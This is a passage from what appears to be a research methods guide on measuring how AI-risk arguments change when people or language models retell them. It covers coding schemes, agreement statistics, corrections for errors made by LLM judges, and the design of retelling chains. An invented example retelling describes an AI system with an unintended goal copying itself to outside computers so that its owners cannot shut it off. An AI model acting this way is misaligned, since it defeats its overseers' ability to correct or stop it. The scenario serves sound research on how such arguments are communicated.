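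- **Causality:** whether the text claims a cause, a correlation, the absence of any relation, or nothing about a relation.
- **Certainty:** a four-point scale from uncertain to certain.
- **Generality:** which of the two versions is more general, if either.
- **Sensationalism:** which of four findings is the most sensational and which the least. A finding's score is the share of times that coders picked it as most sensational minus the share of times they picked it as least, so it runs from −1 to 1.

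The causal claim changed in 54% of pairs and the level of certainty in 60%, while 49% of reports were more general than the paper. News reports and tweets gained certainty at about the same rate (33%), but 67% of tweets became more general, compared with 43% of news reports. In a drift study, "strengthened" could describe a gain in certainty, scope or causal force, so coders should record which one occurred.

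None of the five codes covers sensationalism, because a reteller can make a text more lurid without altering any unit. The best-and-worst method measures it with little effort and seems worth borrowing for arguments about catastrophe. But the scheme has no code for whether premises support a conclusion, because it was designed for single findings, where the question does not arise.

In pilot studies, Wührl and colleagues asked coders to judge all four characteristics together, and agreement was very low. They then gave each characteristic its own task, but agreement remained modest, with an average kappa (a measure explained below) of about 0.2 for causality, certainty and generality. This makes the headline figures harder to interpret, because coders rated the certainty of each finding by itself. If two coders often disagree about one sentence, two equally certain sentences will often get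 different ratings. The software that combined the ratings gave more weight to competent coders, which should have reduced the problem, but some of the 60% is probably noise. A drift study should therefore code presence, strength, additions and support in separate passes, and judge strength with the source unit in view.

### Coding one retelling

Here is an invented retelling of the risk text:

> Customers pay more for AI systems that work for weeks without supervision, so companies will keep building them for hospitals and power stations. If one of these systems learns a goal that its developers did not intend, its owners will very probably miss it in their checks. The system will stay in use and copy itself to outside computers, because its owners would otherwise switch it off. Removing the copies would mean shutting down computers in many countries at once, and some governments are likely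 to refuse, so the system would keep running. The danger that people will permanently lose control of advanced AI is therefore serious. This loss of control could happen within ten years.

| Code | Units |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | P1, P2, P4, H2, C |
| Strengthened | P3, which no longer has "probably" |
| Omitted | A (the economist), N (the 90% figure), H1 ("probably") |
| Addition | "within ten years" |

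P2 is unchanged because "very probably" is a fair paraphrase of a 90% chance, even though the number itself is gone. The two measures are:

Retention = (unchanged + strengthened + weakened + contradicted) ÷ all source units = 6/9, or 67%

Fidelity = unchanged ÷ all source units = 5/9, or 56%

Retention doesn't show the change to P3. It also counts contradicted units as retained, so a retelling that reversed all nine would have a retention of 100% and a fidelity of zero. Fidelity avoids this problem, but it gives an omitted unit the same score as a reversed one. Neither figure includes the invented deadline, which may be what a listener remembers best.

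Omitting "probably" also lowers fidelity by 22 percentage points, a surprisingly large effect for one word, because the codebook records both the lost hedge (H1) and the stronger claim (P3). If the reteller had kept the word, both items would be unchanged and fidelity would be 78%. Recording both changes is reasonable in a study of certainty, but it exaggerates how much of the argument was lost. Counting only the four premises and the conclusion, retention is 100% and fidelity is 80%.

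Another retelling could score the same 67% and 56% by omitting A, P4 and H2 and calling the danger "extreme" instead of "serious". That retelling would not explain why people couldn't just remove the copies, so its conclusion would follow much less well. In the retelling above, the conclusion follows at least as well as in the source, and perhaps slightly better, because P3 is more certain. A retelling can be a stronger argument than the source while reporting less accurately what the author said. Researchers should therefore publish the support codes, the additions, and the numbers of strengthened and weakened units next to the two percentages.

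### Training and blinding the coders

Coder training works best with retellings whose correct codes the researcher already knows. The researcher can write about twenty, plant changes in them, and see which changes the coders miss. The coders then code a batch of pilot retellings separately and discuss every disagreement. If two careful people read a rule differently, the researcher should rewrite the rule. Once the coders agree well enough on a fresh batch, the researcher finalizes the codebook and leaves the pilot codes out of the results. Coders' standards can still shift over several weeks, so it helps to slip a few early retellings into later batches and check that they get the same codes.

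Coders who expect later retellings to be worse may look harder for errors in them. The researcher should remove step numbers, shuffle the retellings, and hide who or what wrote them. In their sensationalism task, Wührl and colleagues similarly hid whether each finding came from a paper or a report. Length is harder to hide, and later retellings are usually shorter. The researcher can mix in some short summaries written directly from the source, so that a short text is not necessarily a late one.

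Coders will know whether an argument is a warning or a reassurance, but they can work without knowing the study's hypothesis or the reteller's views. Afterwards, the researcher can ask them to guess the hypothesis and the retelling step, and can report how often they were right.

Coders can always tell which side an argument is on, so their own opinions can affect how they code it. Suppose a reteller changes "serious danger" to "grave danger". A coder who already thinks the danger is grave may see a synonym, while a skeptic may see a stronger claim. It is better to ask coders for their views before training, recruit equal numbers from each side, and give every retelling to one worried coder and one skeptical coder than to look for neutral coders, because neutrality is hard to verify and many readers would not believe it.

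Two coders from the same side should also code a subset of the retellings. If coders worried about AI risk agree with each other much more than they agree with skeptics, the codes partly reflect the coders' opinions, and the researcher should analyse each side's codes separately. A difference between risk and skeptical arguments that appears only in the skeptics' codes is more likely to come from the coders than from the retellers.

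### Measuring agreement

The percentage of identical codes overstates agreement, because two coders who guessed would sometimes match. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this by dividing the agreement achieved beyond chance by the most that was possible:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two coders each mark about 72% of units as present and the rest as absent. By chance, they would both choose "present" about 52% of the time and both choose "absent" about 8% of the time, for an expected agreement of 60%. If they actually agree on 85% of units, kappa is (0.85 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60), or 0.625, which means they achieved 62.5% of the possible agreement beyond chance.

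Kappa also depends on how common each code is. If both coders mark 90% of units as present, expected agreement rises to 82%, and the same 85% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.17. At the first step of a chain, most units may still be present, so kappa can be low even when coders rarely disagree. A researcher who compares kappa across steps should also report the raw percentages, because a change in the texts can alter kappa and be mistaken for a change in how consistently the coders work. The researcher should also report kappa for hedges separately, since good agreement on premises can hide poor agreement on words like "probably".

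Krippendorff's alpha becomes necessary when there are more than two coders and not all of them code every retelling. It equals 1 minus observed disagreement divided by expected disagreement. With two coders, complete data and unordered codes, it is usually close to kappa. Alpha can also count confusing "weakened" with "strengthened" as a bigger error than confusing "unchanged" with "strengthened". "Omitted" has no place on the scale from "weakened" to "strengthened", so the researcher should calculate alpha once for whether a unit is present, and again for the strength of the units that coders agree are present. A common rule of thumb is to rely on codes with an alpha of at least 0.8 and to treat anything between 0.667 and 0.8 as tentative.

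### Three kinds of machine coding

The simplest automatic measure is a similarity score. Software converts two texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then calculates how close the lists are. The score is useful for checking whether a retelling is still on the same subject, but not for detecting drift. When Ghafouri and Ferrara passed a news article through chains of language models, retention fell to 34% while similarity declined only moderately. A researcher can test a similarity measure on a matched pair, in which the risk text and the skeptical text share most of their words but reach opposite conclusions. If the two texts score 0.9, a retelling that scores 0.9 against its original could either summarize it accurately or reverse its conclusion.

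Entailment models come closer to the codebook. They classify whether one statement follows from another, conflicts with it, or does neither. The researcher has to match each unit with a sentence in the retelling and run the test in both directions. If each follows from the other, the unit is unchanged. "The system will copy itself" implies "the system will probably copy itself", but the reverse does not hold, so a retelling that replaces the second sentence with the first has strengthened the claim. A test of only whether the retelling implies the original would report the unit as present. The two-way test depends on how well the model handles words like "probably" and "some", so the researcher should try it first on the training retellings with planted changes.

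A language-model judge is a general-purpose model that receives the codebook, the source units and a retelling, and returns a code for each unit. It should quote the passage that justifies each code so that people can check it. Koçak and colleagues used two models that worked independently and a third that compared their answers with the source and made the final decision. When the models looked for conflicting premises, they could answer that there were none. A drift study similarly needs to let the judge answer that nothing changed, because otherwise it will report changes that didn't happen.

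To check their system, Koçak and colleagues had two doctoral students extract the arguments from thirty summaries and then review the models' versions. In June 2026, both students accepted 196 of 200 arguments without reservation. That is encouraging, but accepting an answer is easier than reaching it independently. One student had listed a separate conclusion about wealth inequality, which the models had merged into another argument, but did not count this as an omission. That was sensible for that study, but similar leniency in a drift study could lead coders to record an omitted unit as retained. Human coders should therefore finish their own codes before they see the machine's.

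### Correcting a judge's errors

Even a fairly accurate judge can misrepresent how quickly something disappears. Suppose a judge detects 80% of the hedges present in retellings but also wrongly reports 10% of those that are absent. At the start of a set of chains, every hedge is present and the judge reports 80%. Later, only 30% remain. The judge detects 80% of these (24% of the original hedges) and wrongly reports 10% of the missing 70% (another 7%), for a total of 31%. The judge's figures therefore show a fall of 49 percentage points, when the true fall is 70.

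If every hedge disappeared, this judge would still report 10%. The curve would level off there, and a researcher might conclude that a small core of hedges survives indefinitely.

The correction requires two rates. Sensitivity is the share of present hedges that the judge finds, here 80%. Specificity is the share of absent hedges that it correctly treats as absent, here 90%. The reported share is then:

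reported share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) rearranges this equation to find the true share:

true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This gives (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.90 − 1), or 100%, for the start of the chains and (0.31 − 0.10) ÷ 0.70, or 30%, for the later step.

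The researcher has to estimate both rates from a hand-coded sample, which adds uncertainty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that accounts for it. Suppose the judge codes 1,000 hedges at the later step, and people have checked its work on 100 present and 100 absent hedges. The corrected estimate is 30%, give or take about 8 points. A researcher who ignored the judge's errors would report 31%, give or take 3, a misleadingly narrow range. The absent hedges contribute about three times as much to the extra uncertainty as the present ones, so further hand-coding should concentrate on them. Lee and colleagues recommend a small pilot to decide how to divide the hand-coding between the two groups.

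The correction can also make a comparison worse. Suppose half the hedges survive in both risk and skeptical arguments. The judge detects 90% of the surviving hedges in the risk texts but only 70% in the skeptical ones, and in both it wrongly counts 10% of the lost hedges as surviving. It will then report survival rates of 50% for the risk texts and 40% for the skeptical ones. If the researcher corrects both using the average sensitivity of 80%, the estimates become 57% and 43%. The correction widens the gap from 10 points to 14, even though the true rates are equal.

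Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that when language models grade exam answers, their accuracy can depend heavily on which model wrote the answers. He measured a judge's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so a perfect judge scores 1 and a useless one scores 0. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.53 when grading one model's answers and only 0.18 when grading another's. In one comparison, applying the same correction to both models gave a confident result in favour of the wrong one. Finding hedges is a different task from grading exam answers, but the correction uses the same arithmetic. Researchers should estimate a judge's error rates separately for risk and skeptical texts, and for early and late steps, since later retellers may phrase their hedges differently.

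### Combining hand codes with machine codes

Other methods avoid estimating sensitivity and specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a small set of trusted observations with many machine predictions, without assuming anything about the accuracy of the machine. For a simple average, the formula in *PERRY* (2025), a paper on policy evaluation, amounts to:

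estimate = average machine code in the large set + average of (human code − machine code) in the small set

Suppose people and the judge both code a random 200 hedges from one step, and the judge alone codes another 2,000. The judge codes 31% of the 2,000 as present. Among the 200, it codes 64 as present and people code 60, so its rate is 2 percentage points too high. Subtracting this from 31% gives an estimate of 29%.

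The extra machine codes help, but each is worth much less than a hand code. With the judge from the earlier example and a true share near 30%, the 200 hand codes alone would give a margin of error of about 6.4 points. Adding 2,000 machine codes reduces it to about 5.4. *PPI++* (2023) describes a refinement that adjusts how much weight the machine codes get, which would reduce the margin to about 4.8. Reaching that margin without the judge would take roughly 355 hand codes, so the 2,000 machine codes are worth about 155 hand codes.

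Design-based supervised learning extends this idea to regression, which researchers can use to estimate how the loss of hedges depends on step, side and other factors. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*. In one of their simulations, uncorrected machine labels were 90% accurate, but 95% confidence intervals based on them contained the true value only 40% of the time.

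The method first predicts a value for each hedge from the judge's code and whatever else is known about the retelling. Suppose the prediction is 0.8 and each hedge has a 10% chance of being hand-coded. If nobody checks the hedge, its value stays at 0.8. If a coder checks it and finds it absent, the method divides the error by 0.10, because each checked hedge represents about ten, and adds the result to the prediction: 0.8 + (0 − 0.8) ÷ 0.10 = −7.2. This value is meaningless for a single hedge, but the errors average out across the whole sample. The researcher then uses these values in the regression in place of the raw codes.

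This works only if every hedge has a known, nonzero chance of being selected. The researcher can check a larger share of late retellings, but cannot limit the check to those that look suspicious.

These methods treat the hand codes as correct, which is doubtful when the coders hold opposing views on AI. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) extends them by having two people code each item in the hand-coded sample and an adjudicator give a final verdict on a random part of it. The adjudicator can review most of the disagreements but must also see some items on which the coders agreed, since both may be wrong. In the paper's experiments, this reduced the typical error by 10–17% compared with using only the adjudicated items. The result still depends on what the adjudicator counts as correct, so in a study of AI arguments, two people with opposing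 views should fill that role together.

### How the choice of model and prompt changes conclusions

A researcher who uses a language-model judge has to choose the model and write its instructions, and other reasonable choices could change the finding. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large Language Model Hacking* by repeating 37 text-coding tasks from published social science with 18 models. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses and compared the conclusions with those from human labels. Even the strongest group of models led to the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, most often by missing a real effect. The rate varied from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for some ideology and framing tasks, which are closer to what a drift study would code.

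Baumann and colleagues also looked at what a dishonest researcher could do by trying several models and a few rewordings of the prompt, then reporting the most convenient result. This could produce a false positive for 94% of the hypotheses with no true effect, and a significant result in the opposite direction for 68% of real effects. Prompt wording explained less than 1% of the variation in errors overall, and no style of prompt was consistently better, but someone who picks a combination after seeing the results can choose one whose errors happen to favor the conclusion they want. The researcher should therefore choose the model and prompt on pilot data, register them in advance, and report the results of every alternative tried.

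The models in that study are now old, and current ones probably make fewer errors, but the choice of model still matters. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), a review of social simulations built from language models, gave six recent models the instructions from the same studies and asked them to guess each study's purpose. A study passed if the model did not guess correctly. Among studies of opinion and information dynamics, between 23% and 40% passed, depending on the model. This is only indirect evidence about coding, because the test partly measured the models' own knowledge. To resolve the differences between models, the review failed a study if at least half of them recognised its purpose. A drift study could similarly use several judges, provided it also reports each judge's results separately.

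Statistical corrections do not remove the problem either. Baumann and colleagues found that the corrections reduced false positives to the expected rate but could raise the share of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. The false positive rate was around 10% with 100 human labels and no machine labels, compared with 30–40% for uncorrected mixtures of human and machine labels.

For chains of human participants, machine coding is hardly worth these complications. Forty chains of five steps produce 200 retellings, which would take each coder about 33 hours at ten minutes per retelling. A study that can pay 200 participants can usually pay two coders as well. With language models, a hundred chains of a hundred steps, the number that Ghafouri and Ferrara ran for each condition, produce 10,000 retellings, which would take one person nearly 1,700 hours to code. At that scale, it is sensible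 to have a machine judge code everything and people code a random sample from every step that the analysis will compare.

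## Running retelling chains with people

The closest existing model for a study of AI arguments is the experiment in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015). It tracked both what people said about the risks of triclosan, an antibacterial chemical, and how worried they were.

### The triclosan experiment

Moussaïd and colleagues invited 12 people to each of 15 sessions and analysed at most the first ten in each chain. The first participant had three minutes to read each of six articles on a screen. The articles came from the first page of Google results for "Triclosan", so they resembled what people would find at home. The researchers then switched off the computer and brought in the second participant, and the two talked about triclosan for as long as they liked. The second participant talked to the third, and so on. Everyone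 received 15 euros, however well they did.

The researchers transcribed the conversations and coded them for content and for what they call the signal. To code content, they listed the 61 pieces of information that came up in any chain and followed each from one conversation to the next, marking it as distorted if it changed or became imprecise. To measure the signal, two coders labelled every sentence the better-informed speaker said as negative, positive or neutral about triclosan. The signal is the number of negative sentences divided by the total number of negative and positive ones. Neutral sentences are left out, so eight negative sentences and two positive ones give a signal of 0.8.

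Participants marked their judgement on a line from "not dangerous at all" to "extremely dangerous" before and after the conversations. They knew almost nothing about triclosan beforehand, so the first judgement was about chemicals in food and cosmetics generally.

Most of the content disappeared quickly. In the chain that the paper describes in detail, the first speaker mentioned 30 pieces of information. Thirteen reached the next conversation, and three, all distorted, reached the last. Participants added seven pieces along the way, two of which survived to the end. The chains also became less alike. On average, 53% of the information in one chain's first conversation was missing from another's, and by the tenth position, 87% was missing.

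The signal lasted better than the content and became more negative. Curves that Moussaïd and colleagues fitted to their counts imply that by the tenth position, about 24% of the original number of negative statements remained, compared with 11% of the positive ones. Participants who ended up more worried tended to filter out reassurance and pass on warnings, although this correlation was weak (0.25). Listeners' judgements moved towards the slant of what they heard, with a correlation of 0.55.

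A simulation explored where this could lead. Each simulated person has a risk judgement between 0 and 1 and moves part of the way towards the signal they receive:

new judgement = old judgement + s × (signal − old judgement)

The experiment suggested a value of about 0.45 for s, the strength of influence. Someone who starts at 0.3 and hears a signal of 0.8 therefore moves to 0.3 + 0.45 × 0.5, or about 0.53. Before passing the message on, the person randomly adds or removes statements, and a worried person is more likely to add negative ones and remove positive ones. (The paper's printed formulas have these probabilities the wrong way round, so anyone rebuilding the model should swap them.)

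In simulated chains of like-minded people, a balanced message soon shifted to match the group's existing beliefs. Even in a neutral group, a few chance changes could tip a balanced message towards one extreme, and mutual influence then pushed it further. Alarm can therefore grow in the model without any general preference for alarming information. However, the researchers chose the editing rule for simplicity, so people may not edit messages this way.

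The experiment can't show why the real conversations became more negative. Its source articles already leaned negative. In *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, Popovic, Bentele and colleagues (2020) classed 36% of the statements in the same six articles as negative and 9% as positive. Participants also started out fairly worried about chemicals, with an average judgement of about 0.65. They may have favoured bad news, drifted towards what they already thought, or lost positive statements because there were fewer of them. No chain started from mostly reassuring articles or from another subject, either of which would have helped to separate these explanations.

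### Adapting the design to an AI argument

In a study of AI risk arguments, each chain should start from a single matched or control text instead of six articles, and the list of units has to come from that text. Moussaïd and colleagues compiled their list from the conversations, so it omits anything in the articles that no participant mentioned and can't be used to calculate retention.

The signal is also too crude to be the main measure. In the risk text about Clara Weiss, the claim that companies will keep building unsupervised systems is neutral by itself, but the conclusion depends on it. A chain could lose all four premises, end with "AI is dangerous", and still have a perfect signal of 1. The signal takes little work to measure and is worth keeping as a check on slant, but we need the support codes to tell whether a retelling still contains an argument.

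Most people who join an AI study will know more about AI than these participants knew about triclosan, so the researcher needs to know what they believed beforehand. The researcher should also ask them afterwards how likely they find the conclusion and why.

### Memory or text in view

Bartlett's participants wrote from memory. Some recent designs add an unrelated task to make forgetting more likely. For example, the protocol for *Does prestige bias influence the recall and transmission of COVID-19-related information?* has 64 planned chains of four people, with a distraction task between reading and recall.

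Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West (2019), in *Message Distortion in Information Cascades*, let people see the text while they rewrote it. They had considered a memory task but worried that online workers would have to sit idle and could cheat by taking a screenshot. To discourage people from just copying the visible text, they disabled copying and pasting and made each person write a shorter version than the last. The source texts were 16 abstracts from a medical journal, each about 2,000 characters long. They ran eight chains per abstract, in which successive workers cut the text to about 1,000, 500, 250, 125 and finally 64 characters.

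A 64-character summary would lose most of an abstract even if its writer had read the original. The researchers therefore had other people summarise each original directly to each of the five lengths. At a given length, any difference between the chain version and the direct version is due to retelling rather than shortening.

The chains did worse than direct summaries of the same length, especially on the abstract's conclusion, which they represented correctly about 25 percentage points less often. Of the facts still fully intact at 64 characters, 29% in the chains were about who took part in the medical study, compared with 14% in the direct summaries. Conclusions made up 4% in the chains and 13% in the direct summaries. The conclusion was especially likely to be lost or distorted, whereas Bartlett thought that arguments shrink to their conclusions. The texts may explain the difference,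 since the finding of a medical trial is usually more complicated than "AI is dangerous".

Any AI study in which retellings get shorter should borrow the direct summaries. Suppose 40-word retellings at step 5 have an average fidelity of 25%, and 40-word summaries written straight from the source have 45%. Passing the argument along then accounts for 20 of the 75 percentage points lost. Without the summaries, a researcher would have attributed all 75 to drift.

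Having participants retell from memory is better for studying conversation, while letting them see the text is better for studying journalism or online summaries. Neither study compared the two conditions, so a researcher who runs only one should not generalise from it to the other.

### Speech, writing and conversation

Popovic and colleagues reused the triclosan articles but had participants write a message. Participants took up to 17 minutes, and their messages averaged 214 words. In the unstressed group, 43% of the statements were negative and 13% positive, so about 77% of those that took a side were negative. The share in the articles was 80%, so the first written retelling did not make the material more alarming overall. This is compatible with the earlier chains, because the increase there built up over ten positions and a single step may show little of it.

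Written retellings are easier to code and let people take part at different times. Slant can still grow in writing. *Bad News Has Wings* (Jagiello and Hills, 2018) found that messages about nuclear energy, a more dreaded subject than food additives, became more negative as they passed along written online chains. Speech is probably closer to how people explain AI to a friend. A spoken monologue is a reasonable compromise, and *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* describes one way to run it, in which each person hears a short passage, rehearses it alone and then tells it to the next.

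In a free conversation, unlike a monologue or a written message, the listener can ask "why?" This could matter a great deal for arguments. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017), in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, gave large groups a reasoning problem whose correct answer seems wrong at first. The correct answer spread when people could discuss it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers. Arguments also helped it pass along transmission chains.

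The same may not hold for arguments about AI risk. Those earlier arguments relied on information that everyone already accepted, so a doubter could check the reasoning on the spot. Nobody can check in this way whether an advanced AI system would resist shutdown, so many listeners will have to decide whom to trust. Mercier (2019), in *Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs*, studied that situation with a perceptual task in the United States and Japan. Participants saw first-hand evidence that an expert was reliable, and most adopted the expert's answer. When they tried to convince someone else, only a minority mentioned the expert's competence. In a second experiment, other participants only read a description of that competence, and significantly fewer deferred to the expert. An AI risk argument that rests on a researcher's authority could therefore become less persuasive at the first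 retelling, even if its premises are repeated accurately.

The cleanest plan is to run the main experiment with written messages and add a smaller set of free conversations. Coders should then record whether each premise came up spontaneously or in answer to a question.

### The stated audience and the pay

People explain things differently to a worried relative than to a sceptical colleague, so the instructions have to specify an audience. The political scientist Taylor Carlson asked participants to read an article about the 2016 presidential candidates and write a synopsis as if they were going to share it, according to *Talking politics*, an article from Washington University in St. Louis. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues similarly asked the workers in their study to write as if informing another person.

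A retelling study should also test how the final retelling affects readers. In *Through the Grapevine*, Carlson (2019) followed political information from official reports to news articles to people's own messages, and found that the messages differed from the articles. She then randomly assigned a nationally representative sample to read either a news article or someone's message about it. This second experiment measured how the changes affected readers, which coding the messages alone could not do. In an AI study, the researcher could show new participants either the source text or a final retelling and ask how serious they think the danger is.

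Carlson's earlier experiment, *Modeling political information transmission as a game of telephone*, found that the amount of political information fell along online chains. *Through the Grapevine*, WashU's notice about her later book on the subject, summarises her findings that retold news becomes sparser, more biased, less accurate and more mobilizing. Coders of AI arguments should therefore watch for added calls to action, such as "so we should ban it" or "so regulators should leave it alone", neither of which appears in the matched texts.

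For the main experiment, a sensible instruction is "Explain this argument to a friend whose views on AI you don't know." Participants then have a reason to be clear but don't know which side would please the friend. To study audience effects, a researcher can also randomly assign versions in which the friend is already worried about AI or thinks the fears are silly.

Researchers could also pay for accuracy, but it is unclear whether they should. Moussaïd and colleagues paid a flat fee, and Jagiello and Hills offered the chance to win a £20 voucher. Neither study varied the reward, so neither can show whether a bonus for accuracy would reduce drift. It probably would, by making people more careful than they are with friends. A flat fee plus a small bonus for answering a question about the received text would reward reading and leave people free to retell the text as they like. If reviewers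 suspect that the drift comes only from carelessness, the researcher can pay for accuracy in a random half of the chains and see whether the drift disappears there.

### Chain length

In Acerbi's online experiments, 1,080 people formed chains of three. He calls three steps standard and sufficient to reveal which kinds of content people favour. The triclosan results partly support this, because the most information was lost at the first two positions. After that, each remaining piece of information had about a 20% chance of disappearing per step. At that rate, about a third of what remained would survive five more steps and about a tenth would survive ten.

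Detecting slow changes in slant requires longer chains. In Jagiello and Hills's study, messages from the fifth position onwards were significantly more negative than those from the first four, a change that might not have shown up in a three-step chain. Long chains are also necessary for finding an attractor.

Chains of five steps seem a good length for the main experiment, with a few chains of ten to check whether anything new happens later. Each extra step uses a participant who could have started a new chain, and the number of chains matters more than their length for most comparisons.

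### When to ask for opinions

Asking people about AI before they retell an argument reveals the study's topic to them. Asking only afterwards is worse, because reading and retelling change opinions. In the triclosan chains, participants' opinions shifted by an average of 0.19 on the 0–1 scale. Moussaïd and colleagues compared how people filtered the message with their final judgements, so it is unclear whether worry shaped the filtering or the conversation caused the worry. Popovic and colleagues asked for opinions before participants read the articles and still found that more worried participants wrote more negative messages (a correlation of 0.29), which is better evidence that opinions shape retellings.

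The question about people's starting views should also be specific. Popovic and colleagues asked about triclosan itself, although almost none of their participants had heard of it, and average concern was about 30 out of 100. The earlier study asked about chemicals in general, and its average was equivalent to 65. The samples and wording also differed, but a general question about "technology" could similarly mismeasure people's starting views on AI.

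A separate survey about a week earlier avoids most of these problems, especially if the AI questions are mixed with others on vaccines or nuclear power. A random group can skip the survey. If their retellings look like everyone else's, the questions did not influence the results.

### A manipulated condition: acute stress

The study by Popovic and colleagues also shows one way to test a single influence on retelling. Half of the participants gave a speech and did mental arithmetic in front of two interviewers in white coats who had been told to show no emotion. The other half did a similar task without an audience. Everyone then read the six articles and wrote a message for another person. The analysis included 141 people, and each chain ended with its first person.

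Reading the articles raised concern about triclosan by 23 points in the control group but by only 11 in the stressed group. In the stressed group's messages, 37% of statements were negative, compared with 43% in the control group's. Participants who felt more stressed at the time were more concerned, however, so stress does not simply calm people. The researchers attribute the smaller increase to the hormone cortisol, which stayed high after the feeling of stress had passed.

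The stressed group was already about 6 points more concerned before reading, so despite the 12-point difference, the two groups finished only about 6 points apart. The strength of influence, which allows for the starting point, was still much lower under stress (0.23 compared with 0.43). But participants first stated their concern only after the stressful task, so the task may have affected the starting point too. Researchers should measure opinions before any manipulation.

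This one-step design works well for screening ideas. Every participant receives the same material, so one person's mistake cannot affect anyone else, and 140 people give 140 separate retellings. A researcher who suspects that time pressure makes people drop hedges from AI arguments could give half the participants two minutes and the other half ten. If the two groups' retellings don't differ after one step, long chains may not be worth the money, but if they do, only chains can show whether the difference accumulates.

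### Whom to recruit

| Recruits | What their retellings can represent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| General public | Conversations and social media posts | Uneven attention and use of language models |
| Journalists | The move from a specialist text to a wide audience | The experiment leaves out editors and calls to sources |
| Machine-learning researchers | Discussion among people who build AI systems | Their views may depend on where they work |
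| Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue intended goals | Discussion among people who study the risk | The pool is small, and they already know the arguments |

The general public is the best choice for the main experiment because chains need many people and most of them should not know the arguments by heart. Student volunteers are easier to find but less varied. Popovic and colleagues recruited at a university, and their participants were 23 on average.

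Experts are interesting participants, but there may be too few of them to run enough chains. Suppose 60 alignment researchers agree to take part. They could fill only 12 five-step chains, and eight pairs of source texts require at least 16 chains for each text to appear once. If each researcher instead retold a single source text, there would be 60 retellings, or nearly four per text. Three texts each, on different themes, would give 180 retellings, or about 11 per text.

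Scheduling makes long chains of experts even harder to run. *Visuospatial information transfer and task self-assessment* studied chains of autistic and non-autistic adults, and ran each kind of chain when enough suitable people could attend on the same date. Who went into which condition therefore depended on the order of recruitment and people's availability. A similar study of journalists might put everyone who was free on a quiet news day into one group. Written retellings are better here because experts can do them when they have time.

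Experts are probably most useful at the first step. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found that workers who scored well on a test of medical knowledge lost significantly fewer facts when they summarised an original abstract. Within the chains, knowledge made no significant difference to how many facts survived. They suggest that once someone without the knowledge has garbled a text, a better-informed reader can do little to repair it. A chain that starts with a machine-learning researcher or a journalist and continues with the public also resembles how arguments travel, and 40 such chains need only 40 experts.

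Branching produces more chains from the same pool of experts. The researcher can give one expert's retelling to three members of the public, each of whom starts a separate chain. Twenty experts then supply 60 chains, although chains that share an expert are not fully independent. Branching also allows a more controlled comparison. Jagiello and Hills split each chain at the sixth position, where one person received only the previous message and another also received the original articles. Both branches had the same history, so the earlier retellings could not explain a difference between them.

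A retelling chain usually needs to branch only once. If each retelling were passed to three people, a five-step tree would need 121 people, 81 of them at the last step. For this reason, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues passed each retelling to only one person.

The choice of recruits also affects how to interpret a difference in how well people preserve risk and skeptical arguments. If alignment researchers preserve the risk text better, that may be because they find it more convincing or just because they know the argument better. The researcher should also recruit some machine-learning researchers who are skeptical of AI risk, and use the completion test to compare how much of each text the two groups could have guessed.

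### How chains fail

One inattentive reteller can ruin the rest of a chain. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compared summaries based on the best and the worst predecessor at each step. Summaries based on a good predecessor preserved most kinds of fact about as well as direct summaries or better, but a sloppy summary harmed the next one. Inattention typically appears as a sudden loss of most units at one step, often with a very short or generic text ("AI has pros and cons").

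Before the retelling, the researcher should ask each participant one or two easy questions about the text they received, and give the same text to someone else if the participant fails. Replacing people for a poor retelling would be a serious mistake, because the study is meant to measure changes such as a careful reader turning "some governments" into "all governments".

**Dropouts.** Moussaïd and colleagues invited 12 people per session to be safe, but five of the 15 chains still had fewer than ten participants, including one with only seven. Popovic and colleagues scheduled four-person sessions, but only 37.5% of them were full. When chains end early, averages for the later steps come from fewer chains, which may have been unusual from the start. Average fidelity could rise at step 8 only because the least faithful chain stopped at step 7.

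Online chains can avoid this by running in waves. Jagiello and Hills completed the first position in all their chains before opening the second. If someone fails to finish, another person can receive the same message. The researcher still has to count how many people quit after reading each kind of text. If 15% abandon the risk text and 5% the skeptical one, the people who remain in the two groups are no longer comparable, even if everyone who quit is replaced.

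**Guessed hypotheses.** Participants who realise they are in a retelling chain may try to be more accurate than usual, copying hedges and numbers they would normally drop. Others may exaggerate because they think the researcher expects it. At the end, every participant should say in their own words what they think the study was about. If those who guessed correctly retell the argument much more faithfully than the rest, the average across all participants understates ordinary drift. Instructions that mention only the next reader can make the purpose harder to guess, as can having each person also retell a short text on an unrelated subject.

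**Retellings by language models.** A participant can paste the text into a chatbot, ask for a summary and submit the result. Disabling copy and paste, a reasonable precaution in 2019, can't stop someone from photographing the screen and typing out the chatbot's answer. None of the chain studies described here gives a current rate of model use, and any rate would depend on the platform, the pay and the month, so researchers have to estimate it for their own study.

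Even if few participants use a model to write their retellings, many chains will include model-written text. If one participant in ten uses a model, and they do so independently, only 59% of five-step chains are entirely human. If three in ten do, the figure is 17%. Ghafouri and Ferrara's model chains converged on moderate confidence, so a few model-written retellings could also make it look as if people moderate extreme claims.

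Model use may show as smooth prose with an even structure, or as a long answer that appears all at once. It may also restore a missing premise that the participant can't explain afterwards. Each sign has innocent explanations, and rejecting people for writing well would bias the sample towards those who don't. Several measures work better together:

- Ask for retellings from memory in a few minutes, with pasting disabled, and record the timing of keystrokes. The consent form has to mention the recording.
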